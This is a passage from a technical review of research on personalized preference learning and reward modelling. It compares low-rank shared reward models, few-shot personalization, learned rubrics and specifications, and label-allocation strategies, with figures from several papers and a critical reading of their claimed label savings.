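Here the concepts point in unrelated directions, so labels on one do not reduce the number needed for another. Expressing K such concepts takes K shared functions, so k = K and a low-rank model saves no labels. Im and Li checked this assumption on statements representing different personas, such as "risk-averse" or "agreeable". After they subtracted a component common to all the personas, the personas were nearly at right angles in the features of Llama 2 7B. When they fine-tuned the whole model on 1 to 16 personas, training separated preferred answers from rejected ones more slowly as the number of personas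 grew, including on new statements.

Combining different people's preferences in one model can be harder still. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali et al., 2025) examines DPO and similar methods. With full feedback from each type of user, such a method can learn the best policy given enough data, but no such method that is guaranteed to do so is sample-efficient.

### When the wanted style depends on the prompt

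The formula for r_t is the same whether t stands for a person, a task or a style. In practice, a user's account can identify the person, and a person's tastes may stay fairly stable across prompts. The prompt usually reveals the task. But labels for different tasks come from different prompts, so they may not vary in the same features. For instance, comparisons between pieces of code may contain little information about warmth.

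The style a person wants often changes with the prompt. Someone may want a one-line answer about a train time and a long, gentle one about a bereavement. If the ten mixing weights could change freely between prompts, each prompt would add ten unknowns per person. With 20 candidate answers, each prompt has only 19 reward differences to learn even without sharing, so most of the benefit of sharing would disappear.

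One solution, used in a second version of PAL, is to make the shared functions depend on the prompt while keeping each person's weights fixed. A single shared function can then reward short answers to factual questions and long answers to emotional ones, and one weight is enough to represent anyone whose preference for length switches in this way. Puech and colleagues' feature for how well a teaching style suits the question works similarly.

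This solution needs more shared functions if people switch styles in different ways. Suppose there are 20 kinds of prompt and each person has a separate set of ten weights for each kind. A newcomer then has 200 unknown weights instead of 10 and, at 100 labels per weight, needs 20,000 labels instead of 1,000. The newcomer also has to label pairs of every kind, because labels on factual questions would give no information about the ten weights for emotional questions.

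## What have experiments with shared preference models measured?

Researchers need learning curves for both a shared model and a baseline to measure how many labels sharing saves. Each curve shows how accuracy grows with the number of labels. If the shared model reaches 65% accuracy with 100 labels per person and the baseline needs 150, the shared model needs a third fewer labels. Most experiments compare methods at only one number of labels. They can show that sharing improves accuracy, but not how many labels it saves. The baseline might need 50 or 5,000 extra labels to match a gain of three percentage points, depending on how steeply its curve rises.

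### LoRe: shared functions and personal weights

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested a low-rank reward model on three datasets. The model uses 4,096 fixed features of each prompt and answer, taken from a pretrained reward model. Like Park and colleagues' method, LoRe fits the shared reward functions and a first group's mixing weights together, then fits only the weights for each newcomer. As in PAL, the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Bose and colleagues chose the number of shared functions, between 2 and 50, based on accuracy on held-out data.

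The table compares LoRe with a single reward function for everyone, fitted to the same features. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model favours the answer the person chose, so guessing scores 50%. "Known people" supplied the labels used to fit the shared functions, and their columns show accuracy on new comparisons from the same people.

| Data | People | Labels per known person / newcomer | Known people: one function → LoRe | Newcomers: one function → LoRe |
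|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very different tastes | 2,000 simulated | 45 / 9 | 86.3% → 94.3% | 86.4% → 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, similar tastes | 2,000 simulated | 45 / 9 | 93.2% → 96.0% | 93.1% → 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 40 real | 100 / 50 | 60.0% → 65.0% | 60.0% → 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 40 real | 150 / 50 | 63.2% → 66.2% | 64.3% → 66.7% |
| PRISM conversations | 1,286 real | about 4 / about 4 | 64.0% → 71.0% | 61.0% → 71.0% |

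PersonalLLM suits LoRe unusually well. Each simulated person's reward is a mixture of scores from the same ten existing reward models, so the low-rank assumption is nearly true by construction. Each label compares the person's highest-scoring answer out of eight with the lowest, without noise. With ten shared functions, LoRe had about 51,000 parameters to learn from 45,000 labels. The earlier rough estimate for the same number of people, at 100 labels per parameter, was 5.1 million labels. The clear-cut comparisons explain part of this difference. The features also help, because they come from a model already trained to judge answers.

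### What the gain is worth in labels

Only the Reddit data were tested with two different numbers of labels per person, so a reduction in labels can be calculated only for them. They come from 40 paid workers who chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. With 100 labels per known person, LoRe is more accurate than the single reward function with 150, both for known people and for newcomers. LoRe therefore needs at least a third fewer labels from known people, a reduction of at least 1,000 from 3,000.

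However, LoRe also needs 50 labels from each newcomer, while the single function needs none. The 20 newcomers supplied 1,000 labels, which brought LoRe's total to 3,000, the same as the single function's. With that total, LoRe was about two points more accurate.

Two later papers report new runs of LoRe on the Reddit data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) introduces a competing method that learns good starting weights for new users, and *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds unlabelled answers.

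| | One function, 150 labels: known people / newcomers | LoRe, 100 labels: known people / newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 63.2% / 64.3% | 65.0% / 66.2% |
| *One Adapts to Any* | 68.1% / 68.2% | 68.1% / 68.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | 64.4% / 65.2% | 65.3% / 68.4% |

LoRe with 100 labels at least matches the single reward function with 150 in every comparison, which is evidence that LoRe needs about a third fewer labels. But the margins are small, and results typically vary by about a point between random splits of the data. In *One Adapts to Any*, the single reward function scored 67.8% with only 100 labels per person, higher than any LoRe result in the original paper, so differences in set-up evidently mattered more than personalization.

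The number of labels equivalent to a one-point gain in accuracy also depends on the set-up. Fifty more labels per person raised the single function's overall accuracy by 3.7 points in Bose and colleagues' experiment, but by only 0.3 in *One Adapts to Any*. If the curves were straight lines, a one-point gain would be equivalent to about 14 labels per person in the first experiment and about 170 in the second. A large label equivalent means little when the curve is nearly flat.

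Reported results differ more sharply on PRISM, a collection of live conversations in which participants from 75 countries rated models' replies. Bose and colleagues report a ten-point gain for newcomers who gave fewer than four labels on average. In *One Adapts to Any*, LoRe scored 63.1% for newcomers, slightly below the single function's 64.2%. The smaller effect seems more plausible, since four yes-or-no answers can separate at most 16 kinds of people. The method proposed in *One Adapts to Any* reached 64.9% with features from the same generation of reward model and 65.2% with features from a newer one.

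Accuracy varied widely from person to person around those averages. For the tenth of PRISM newcomers whom the new method predicted worst, it was 37.9%, lower than random guessing would achieve. Some of this is due to chance, because each person has only a few test comparisons and this group was selected for its low accuracy.

### Adding answers without labels

PerSPL starts from the same kind of low-rank model as LoRe and tries to learn more from each person's labels. It scores a large pool of unlabeled single answers and treats those with clearly high or low scores as good or bad for that person. It then trains on these provisional labels together with the real ones.

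This requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which ordinary preference labels do not provide. Xu and colleagues give the example of two answers to one prompt that score 101 and 100, and two answers to another that score 1 and 0. Both pairs are in the right order, but any single cut-off between good and bad would misjudge at least one answer. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. If the penalty fully succeeds, the scores in both pairs become 0.5 and −0.5.

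On the Reddit data, PerSPL with 100 labels per known person reached 70.7% for known people and 70.1% for newcomers. LoRe with 150 labels reached 65.2% and 67.7%, so PerSPL's use of unlabelled answers saved at least a third of the known people's labels relative to LoRe. The method from *One Adapts to Any* came within one percentage point of PerSPL without using unlabelled answers, and its results hardly changed between 100 and 150 labels, so that comparison doesn't show a useful saving.

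Xu and colleagues also used votes from real visitors to Chatbot Arena, with 25 labels per known person and 12 per newcomer. For newcomers, the single function scored 78.1%, LoRe 78.4% and PerSPL 81.0%. For known people, they scored 80.3%, 81.3% and 83.0%, respectively. Like all the PersonalLLM and PRISM results above, these are gains at a fixed number of labels.

### Sharing compared with separate models

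None of these experiments trains a separate reward function for each person on only that person's labels, although the 80-fold saving in the theory is relative to that baseline. The comparison would have been possible on the Reddit data, where each worker had about 2,000 training labels.

*SharedRep-RLHF* compares sharing across groups with the separate models of MaxMin-RLHF. The experiments use two simulated groups and include no newcomers. In a film-review task, the majority wants short reviews, while the minority cares mostly about whether reviews are positive and somewhat about length. In a school mathematics task, the majority mainly wants brevity and the minority mainly wants guiding questions. The researchers varied the minority's share of the data and measured how well the final language model's answers to test prompts satisfied the minority.

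| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: separate → shared | Mathematics: separate → shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.24 → 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 → 0.69 | 0.14 → 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.19 → 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | 0.32 → 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 → 0.72 | 0.30 → 0.27 |

For reviews, the shared model does better with a 1% minority than separate models do with a 20% minority, which suggests that sharing reduces the number of minority labels needed by a factor of more than 20. The factor is only five when the same experiment is measured by how often each model's answers beat those of a model trained on the true rewards. On that measure, the shared model scored 25.3% with a 1% minority, and separate models scored 25.2% with a 5% minority.

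The mathematics results are harder to interpret. Separate models needed a 15% minority to match the shared model's performance with a 1% minority. But the shared model got worse as the minority supplied more labels, and it did worse than separate models at 15% and 20%. A method that learns about the minority from its labels should improve with more of them, so this decline is another sign that the gains do not come from the low-rank structure.

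### Labels from a newcomer

Bose and colleagues varied the number of labels per newcomer. With more labels, LoRe's accuracy rose steadily on all three datasets, while PAL's changed little. The single reward function ignores the newcomer's labels, so its accuracy stays constant. Because extra labels can't raise it to LoRe's level, there is no ratio between the numbers of labels the two methods need to reach the same accuracy.

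PAL did much better in its own paper, on an easier task. Chen and colleagues used the Reddit summaries but replaced the workers' choices with a rule under which one group always prefers the longer summary and the other the shorter. With ten labels per newcomer, PAL reached 92.8% for known people and 91.6% for newcomers. A personalized version of DPO reached 91.0% for known people and 55.3% for newcomers.

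That baseline ignores newcomers' ten labels and treats them all alike, so the 36-point gap shows only that ten labels are better than none. The task also has only two kinds of people, and PAL had two prototypes, so it had to learn only one number for each newcomer. On PRISM, where real people made the choices, Bose and colleagues measured 70.8% accuracy for PAL on people seen in training but only 59.0% on newcomers, two points below the single reward function.

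Two papers report results with very few labels. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a language model that judges answers on behalf of a particular user, and tests it on votes from Chatbot Arena. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write personalized answers and measure how often its answers beat the original model's. The two rows use different measures, so results can be compared only within each row.

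| Labels per person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P-GenRM*: accuracy on real votes | 59.8% | 64.6% | 72.7% | 72.5% | – |
| Singh and colleagues: win rate with simulated users | 65.7% | 69.3% | – | 72.1% | 82.6% |

P-GenRM gains nothing from a fourth label, and its developers chose to use three, while FSPO was still improving at eight labels. Three binary labels can distinguish at most eight kinds of people, and eight can distinguish at most 256, so part of the difference may come from how varied the people are.

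### FSPO: learning to adapt from examples

FSPO trains a model on many simulated users so that it learns to infer a person's preferences from a few labels, without an explicit list of shared reward functions. Each training prompt contains several labels from one simulated user, followed by a new question, and training adjusts the model to favour the answer that this user prefers. To adapt the model to a new user, the developer puts that person's labels in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

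Singh and colleagues generated more than a million labels with language models. For general questions, they wrote 1,500 personas that vary in age, sex and region. If a persona was too vague to settle a comparison, a model picked an answer at random and added a matching detail to the description. On average, this made the simulated people's choices about as predictable as a 97–3 split, up from 66–34. Real people are unlikely to be so consistent, and noisier answers would require more labels.

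With one label from a new simulated user, FSPO won 65.7% of comparisons against the original model, a small version of Llama 3.2. Without special training, the same model won 63.2% when its prompt included eight labels, the number used in FSPO's main result. FSPO therefore did better with one-eighth as many labels from the new user, but it also needed a large number of synthetic labels, which took computation but no human time.

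The first few labels look less valuable when FSPO is compared with another baseline. A model trained on the synthetic preferences in the ordinary way, with no labels from the newcomer, had a win rate of 72.4%. FSPO needed four labels to reach 72.1%, and it outperformed this baseline only with more labels, reaching 82.6% with eight.

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people online. Each person labelled nine pairs of answers and then judged answers to 11 new questions. The researchers did not retrain the model on human data. Participants preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and preferred them to answers from a model trained to imitate the synthetic answers 72% of the time. The researchers matched the answers' length, format and number of suggestions so that these would not sway participants' choices.

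The study shows that training on simulated people can produce answers that real people prefer, but not how much the nine personal labels contributed. The impersonal model, which had a 72.4% win rate in simulation, was not included in the human evaluation, and a general improvement like that model's could alone account for a 68% win rate. Giving FSPO someone else's nine labels as a control would separate the effect of personal labels from general improvement.

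On PRISM, Singh and colleagues report that FSPO predicted 82.8% of people's choices, compared with 61.7% for an impersonal model, which is another accuracy gain at a fixed budget. The 82.8% figure is far above the roughly 65% in *One Adapts to Any*, but the short account of the test doesn't give the number of labels per person or the split between known and new people.

### Carrying preferences to new styles

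Singh and colleagues tested whether a model can combine stylistic preferences it learned separately. They trained FSPO on simulated readers of film, television and book reviews whose preferences varied either between positive and negative reviews or between short and long ones. They then tested it on readers with combined preferences, such as for short, negative reviews.

With eight labels per reader, FSPO's win rate was 80.4% for the styles in the training data and 73.6% for the new combinations. With four labels, it reached 71.3% on the new combinations. A model trained to imitate preferred answers, with the same kind of examples in its prompt, reached 70.7% with eight labels. FSPO therefore needed at most half as many labels to match that model for a reader with a new combination of tastes. None of these readers cared about anything absent from the training data, such as humour, so the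 test does not measure how well FSPO handles tastes that are not combinations of the learned ones.

*APM* (2026) tests a method that assigns each user one stylistic principle and a direction (more or less of that quality). With a 27-billion-parameter model, the method's win-to-loss ratio was 1.79, and it would have been 2.88 if the method had always assigned the right principle. The researchers attribute the gap to the simple labels used to train the assignment, and conclude that closing it requires richer information, such as a score for every principle. One detailed rating may therefore replace several labels, though it requires more effort from the person giving it.

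Evidence about different subjects and tasks is less direct. Askell and colleagues found that pretraining on forum data improved accuracy on unrelated tasks with the same number of labels. The personalization studies usually use the same kind of material for labeling and testing, whether summaries or chatbot replies.

### How many shared functions do people need?

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for a small set of preferences that could explain most choices. They began with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena and kept the 18,319 that were in English, had a single exchange and did not end in a tie. For each one, GPT-4o suggested why the voter might have preferred the winning answer, for example because it was more concise.

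This produced 4,469 distinct reasons. GPT-4o grouped them into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data. The most common were clarity (48% of conversations), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%).

These 21 categories contain more than 89% of the 4,469 distinct reasons. The paper's summary instead states that they capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals, which is a different measure. Counting distinct reasons gives more weight to categories with many rewordings. Conciseness, for example, appeared in 15% of conversations but accounts for only 28 of the reasons (0.6%), even though people may well disagree about length more than about most other qualities.

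Vodrahalli and colleagues also showed 50 people pairs of answers and asked which reasons had led someone else to choose the winner. More than 70% of responses included the reason that GPT-4o had given for that pair, and about 8% selected "other". The categories are therefore a plausible way to describe why people choose one answer over another. But neither test follows the same person across many choices, so neither measures how people differ. Nearly everyone wants accuracy, for example, and a model doesn't need a personal weight for a preference that everyone shares equally.

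A low-rank model might need fewer than 21 functions if tastes are correlated, or more if one word covers several tastes. Vodrahalli and colleagues found signs that one word can cover several tastes. For programming questions, "concise" often refers to the code itself. Humour hardly matters for those questions, but it does for questions about the arts.

Direct tests have found no consistent best number of shared components, partly because each method shares a different kind of component. *One Adapts to Any* used two shared functions. In *P-GenRM*, 50 shared prototypes of users worked best, raising accuracy from 72.7% to 74.3% on Chatbot Arena and from 65.3% to 67.5% on PRISM, while 100 or 125 did slightly worse. In *PrefReward* (2026), 41 preference categories led to better personalized text than 5 or 10, measured by overlap with reference texts. On a large dataset of human choices between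 images, Chen and colleagues' PAL beat earlier reward models even with a single prototype. They suspect that strict annotator instructions in such datasets had removed most differences in taste.

The best number of shared functions also depends on how many labels each person gives. Twelve labels, as in the Chatbot Arena test of PerSPL, cannot determine 21 separate weights, even if 21 is the right number for describing people. With so few labels, a model with two or three shared functions may predict a new person's choices better because it has fewer weights to estimate.

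## Can a few written rules replace many labels?

A reward model stores what it learns from labels as numerical weights, but a developer can also store that information as written rules, such as "give exactly as many items as the user asked for". In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) derived such rules from 70 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2, which measures how often a model picks the better answer. The language model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% with the rules, while a reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. They describe this as a 370,000-fold reduction in data.

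### From pairs to rules

First, a language model reads one labelled pair at a time and writes criteria to explain the person's choice. A second model, the judge, then uses these criteria to compare the two answers. If the judge picks the answer the person rejected, the first model revises the criteria and the judge tries again, up to ten times. On human-labelled pairs, the judge picked the preferred answer 86% of the time with the initial criteria and 96% after revision.

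Different pairs often produce the same criterion in different words, so the method prunes the list after every ten pairs. It turns each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning and places the vectors in the columns of a matrix E. A set of n criteria then has the score

½ · log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n)),

where ε is a tolerance that Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. The score is high when the vectors point in many different directions. If every vector has length 1, a single criterion scores 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves the score at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. A third criterion that copies one of those two lowers it to 1.07, so the method would leave it out.

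The method stops reading pairs once new criteria no longer differ enough in meaning from the old ones to raise the score. This happened after 70 pairs and left about 60 criteria, which a model grouped under five headings: accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, completeness and faithfulness to the context. The stopping rule doesn't check whether new criteria make the judge more accurate.

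The judge needs no training. The developer puts the finished rules in the judge's instructions and uses them for every new prompt. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar method to a judge that can assess images, and uses the judge's verdicts as rewards for training.

### What the judge already knew

The 370,000-fold figure leaves out how well the judge did without any rules. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench 2 and average accuracy over four benchmarks, including RewardBench 2.

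| | Preference pairs used | RewardBench 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rules | 0 | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, grading prompt from another benchmark | 0 | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, five labelled examples | 5 | 72.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, learned rules | 70 | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Reward model built on Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 78.2% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rules | 0 | 43.8% | 59.4% |
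| Llama 3.1 8B, learned rules | 70 | 45.4% | 61.8% |
| Reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B | 40 million | 86.5% | 90.9% |

Without any rules, Qwen3-8B was almost as accurate on average as the reward model trained on 26 million pairs. The reasoning behind the 370,000-fold figure would therefore imply that zero labels can replace 26 million. The learned rules raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy by 2.8 points.

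Llama 3.1 8B was a much weaker judge, and the rules barely helped it on RewardBench 2. A reward model built on the same model scored 86.5% after training on 40 million pairs, so many labels gave it abilities that the rules could not. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method amplifies a judge's existing ability and cannot substitute for it.

Seventy yes-or-no labels carry at most 70 bits, far less than a page of detailed rules. This suggests that most of the rules' content comes from what the models already know and from the text of the prompts and answers, which requires no human judgement. Rules derived from machine-labelled pairs also did nearly as well as rules derived from human choices (averages of 84.4% and 84.6%), so evidently language models already largely share these preferences with people.

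The comparison also includes machine labels. Both reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, for which human annotators worked on only about one million pairs, so the ratio for human labels alone is at most about 14,000.

Rules can still be a cheap way to produce labels for ordinary training. Xie and colleagues had a judge use the learned rules to label answers to new prompts, then trained a small model on those labels with DPO. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 54.2%, compared with 55.1% when a Skywork reward model supplied the labels. After a correction for style, the win rates were 57.0% with the rule-based labels and 50.3% with the Skywork labels.

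### One specification from 20 pairs

Written rules can also guide the model that produces the answers. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) have a language model read 20 preference pairs and propose principles that explain them. Their program merges principles with similar meanings, tests them on held-out pairs, and ranks them by how often they apply and how often they are right. Another model turns the best principles into a specification of 150 to 300 words, which the developer places before every user's prompt.

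Krishnan and colleagues gave such specifications to Qwen 2.5 32B and compared its answers with those of the same model after DPO training on about 1,000 pairs. A judge model chose the answers written with the specification 75% of the time, averaged over seven datasets. But against the original model, the two methods had almost equal average win rates, 70% for the specification and 71% for DPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two methods with those win rates should each beat the other about half the time, so the judge's choices do not fit a single scale of quality.

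Even if the two methods are equally good, the experiment does not show that DPO needs 50 times as many labels. Krishnan and colleagues trained DPO with only one label budget and one group of settings, and it might have done as well with 200 pairs. In a separate test with a different judge, the specification's average win rate over DPO barely changed as pairs were added, at 64% with 10 pairs, 65% with 20 and 62% with 50.

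Krishnan and colleagues take the flat curve to mean that 20 random pairs already contain most of what there is to learn. But the curve would also be flat if the models mostly wrote the specifications they would have written without seeing any pairs. Testing a specification based on no pairs would help distinguish these explanations, but the study did not do this.

An indirect test is whether the principles help a judge predict which answer the dataset marks as better. Krishnan and colleagues first had a judge choose without the principles, then had it count how many principles each answer satisfied.

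| Dataset | Judge alone | Judge with principles |
|---|---|---|
| Code with and without planted bugs | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Therapy replies | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Replies to confident misconceptions | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| Technical questions from Stack Exchange | 74.0% | 69.0% |
| Secure and vulnerable code | 45.0% | 66.7% |

The principles made a large difference only for secure code, where the judge alone did worse than random guessing. On the other four datasets, average accuracy fell slightly, from 85.3% to 84.1%. In most of these domains the judge already held the preference. (A principle that a judge doesn't need may still help a model write, because recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one.)

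The method failed on HH-Helpful, a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies to all kinds of requests. Against the original model, the specification won only 55% of the time, which is within the margin of error of a tie, while DPO won 70%. One specification for this dataset included instructions to skip apologies and preparatory steps and to give concrete numbers, which suit some requests better than others. Using up to 50 pairs did not solve the problem. Krishnan and colleagues recommend the method for narrow domains, where a few principles can express the preference.

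They also note that all their results rely on model judges and that they ran no human study. The choice of judge mattered. With the same settings, the specification's win rate over DPO on HH-Helpful was 29% when judged by Gemma, a Google model, and 58% when judged by GLM-5.1, the main judge. In a check against known labels, GLM-5.1 was right on 12 of 20 pairs from the misconceptions dataset, and random guessing would do at least that well a quarter of the time. GLM-5.1 also gave no usable verdict on about 70% of the therapy comparisons.

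### A bank of criteria for all prompts

If one short specification cannot cover every kind of request, a developer can keep a longer list of rules and select from it. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a single bank of 1,024 criteria for all prompts and applies six of them to each prompt. For each labelled pair, a language model proposes two to six criteria intended to favour the preferred answer, and the method then merges near-duplicates.

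For each criterion i, a judge compares two answers and returns a number zᵢ between −1.25 and 1.25, which is positive if the first answer does better. The overall score for the first answer over the second is

F = Σ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ.

The weight wᵢ is the criterion's general importance, and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to prompt x. A small neural network estimates αᵢ(x) from the prompt's words. Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, with F in place of the difference in reward. The method is therefore a reward model that computes a weighted sum of features, but people can read the features, and the weights change with the prompt.

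Training lasts three rounds. Between rounds, the method finds pairs it gets wrong or barely gets right. A language model writes a plausible but worse answer to each pair's prompt, and the method looks for new criteria that distinguish the good answer from the bad ones. It then removes criteria that are redundant or have little effect.

The bank helped most on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 difficult pairs in which superficial features often mislead judges. The judge alone was right on 55.2% of pairs, and on 59.0% when it wrote its own criteria for each prompt. With the bank it reached 82.8%, close to the 83.1% it reached with criteria people had written for each prompt. The same bank also helped four other judges, raising average accuracy across all five from 57.4% to 80.6%. On these pairs, the labels supplied information that the judges had not been using.

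However, this took about 36,600 labelled pairs, more than 500 times as many as Xie and colleagues used. The bank saves people from writing criteria for every prompt, but the experiment does not show that it needs fewer preference labels than an ordinary reward model. Much of the gain also depends on the numerical weights. When Sun, Li and colleagues gave the selected criteria equal weight, accuracy fell to 64.3%, erasing two-thirds of the improvement over the judge alone.

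On general benchmarks, the bank made almost no difference, averaging 87.2% compared with 87.0% for the judge alone. It lowered accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench from 91.4% to 82.8%. Only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concerned safety, because the training data contained few pairs about refusing requests. The bank also had no criterion for whether an answer had done the task. When a user asked a model to polish a self-introduction, the judge using the bank ranked a list of suggestions above the polished text.

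### New criteria for each query

Research reports need more specific criteria, because a report on a tax law has to cover different points from a report on a vaccine. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, trained a model to write a new set of weighted criteria for each query. For each of 5,651 pairs of reports, three experts chose the one they preferred, which gave about 17,000 judgements. The team used about 80% of the pairs for training.

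During training, the model writes several sets of criteria for a query, and a judge scores both reports against each set. The model earns a reward when the report that most experts preferred gets the higher score, with smaller adjustments for the criteria's format and apparent quality. The table shows how often different criteria ranked new pairs correctly.

| Criteria | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One general set, written by people | 48.8% |
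| New set for each query, written by Qwen3-30B without training on the labels | 58.5% |
| New set for each query, written by GPT-5 | 60.8% |
| New set for each query, written by Qwen3-30B after training on the labels | 65.7% |

Writing separate criteria for each query added nearly ten points without preference labels. Training on about 4,500 labelled pairs added another seven. But the general criteria came from an earlier benchmark, and Lv and colleagues did not learn a general set from their own pairs, so the comparison may exaggerate the advantage of separate criteria over good shared ones.

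Lv and colleagues' approach uses criteria specific to each query, but a new query needs no labels because the model has learned from labels on other queries what experts tend to value. The approach does need a large initial set of labels, and each one takes longer than usual because the expert has to read two long reports.

More labels might still help, because the practical upper limit on accuracy may be higher than the 71.4% given by Lv and colleagues. That figure is how often any two experts agreed on a pair, but the model has to predict the majority vote of three experts, which is less noisy than one expert's opinion. If experts split about 83–17 on every pair, two of them would agree about as often as observed, yet a model that always chose the more popular report would match the majority vote 92% of the time.

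The learned criteria were also useful for training a system that writes reports. On a separate benchmark scored by model judges, the system scored 49.3 when trained with the learned criteria, 43.4 with criteria from GPT-5 and 42.9 with the general set.

### Rules about one person

A judge is less likely to have already learned a preference that is specific to one person. *PREDICT*, by Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), is an early attempt to infer such preferences in words. It learns from a user's writing, such as emails and summaries, instead of from comparisons.

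The system attempts the user's task with the preferences it has inferred so far. A language model compares the result with the user's own version, revises the preferences to explain the differences, and tries again, up to three times. It also splits each preference into components. For example, "Write as if the events could happen, with emojis" becomes one preference for conditional expressions and another for emojis, so the system can drop one and keep the other.

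It then scores each component against the user's other writing, from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong support). After at least two checks, it removes any component whose average score is below 0.25. For a new task, it finds up to five relevant earlier examples, merges the preferences inferred from them and follows the result when writing.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues measured how well the writing matched the user's true preferences, with 0% for a system that knew none of them and 100% for one that was told them all. Averaged over emails and summaries, PREDICT scored about 73%, compared with 32% for CIPHER, an earlier method that also infers preferences in words. Showing the language model the user's earlier writing scored about 78%, and combining those examples with the inferred rules scored 91%. The rules therefore improved results when added to the examples but did not replace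 them. GPT-4o played all the users, and there was no human trial. A writing sample takes a person much more effort than a preference label.

*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how specific such rules are to one person, using product reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines by real people. A language model wrote rules from each person's earlier texts, and a judge checked whether the person's new texts and AI imitations of them satisfied every rule. For product reviews, 93.1% of the genuine texts passed, but so did 93.0% of the best AI imitations. For Reddit posts and headlines, the best imitations passed slightly more often than the genuine texts.

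Qiu and colleagues then trained the rule-writing model on many people's histories, rewarding it for rules that separated genuine texts from imitations. Genuine texts now passed more often than the best imitations, by 2.6 percentage points for reviews, 7.8 for Reddit posts and 1.8 for headlines. The trained model also wrote rules that distinguished people it had not seen, in a different product category. A new person supplies only their earlier writing, but the model must first learn from many other people which habits distinguish writers.

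## How should a fixed number of labels be spread over prompts and answers?

A developer who can pay for 10,000 preference labels can spread them over 10,000 prompts, one label each, and this can work well if all prompts share one reward function. But if every prompt is a separate problem, the developer has to concentrate the labels on a few prompts, because one label gives little information about any of them.

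Under a shared reward function, labeling the same pair of answers several times can waste labels. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of 4,096 features, so each label gives information only about the feature difference between two answers. Labels on 10,000 different pairs can cover every direction in feature space. If the developer instead collects five labels on each of 2,000 pairs, at least 2,096 independent directions get no information. With a budget of 100,000 labels, repetition would do much less harm, because five labels per pair would still cover 20,000 pairs.

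### More prompts or more answers to each

New pairs can come from new prompts or from more answers to the same prompts. Sorting five answers takes at most seven error-free comparisons and reveals the order of all ten pairs. With 700 labels, a developer can learn the order of 1,000 pairs by sorting five answers at each of 100 prompts, or of 700 pairs by labeling one pair at each of 700 prompts. But the ten pairs at one prompt involve only four independent differences in reward, so the 1,000 pairs contain 400 independent differences, compared with 700 when every label goes to a new prompt.

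Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this choice using the same number of labels for each option, though the labels were for evaluating reward models rather than training them. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which made 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the copy's accuracy on a test set and the quality of the answers it led to. A test set is useful if accuracy on it predicts that quality.

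They then simulated an annotator who makes errors according to the Bradley–Terry model, and counted every comparison needed to sort the answers. When best-of-N selected the final answers, using more answers per prompt made a better test set for the same number of comparisons, but on a small budget the benefit quickly shrank as answers were added. More answers per prompt had no significant advantage when the developer trained the language model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. These results are weak evidence about training labels, because a test set only has to be good enough to rank reward models, not to train one.

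### Choosing prompts by how much their answers differ

Some prompts offer little to learn. A model asked "Are you an AI assistant?" gives nearly the same reply every time, so a preference between two replies says almost nothing. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure this with the variance of

σ(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′))

over pairs of answers that the model writes to prompt x, where r̂ is an existing reward model. The variance is zero if all the answers are equally good, and it cannot exceed 0.25. If half the answers have a reward 3 higher than the other half, the variance is about 0.10. If the difference is only 0.4, the variance is about 0.005.

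Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO gradient at a prompt is at most proportional to the cube root of this variance. In the example, this limit is 2.8 times lower when the difference is 0.4 than when it is 3. When the gradient is small, training on the prompt barely changes the model. Because the result is an upper limit, a high variance allows large changes but does not guarantee that they occur or improve the model.

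Guo and colleagues generated five answers to each prompt, ranked the prompts by variance and trained models with DPO on either the top half or a random half. The reward model also supplied the labels. They repeated this for two language models and two datasets, and tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a model judge compares answers with reference answers. After a correction for answer length, the models trained on the top half scored higher in all four cases, by between 0.2 and 3.4 percentage points.

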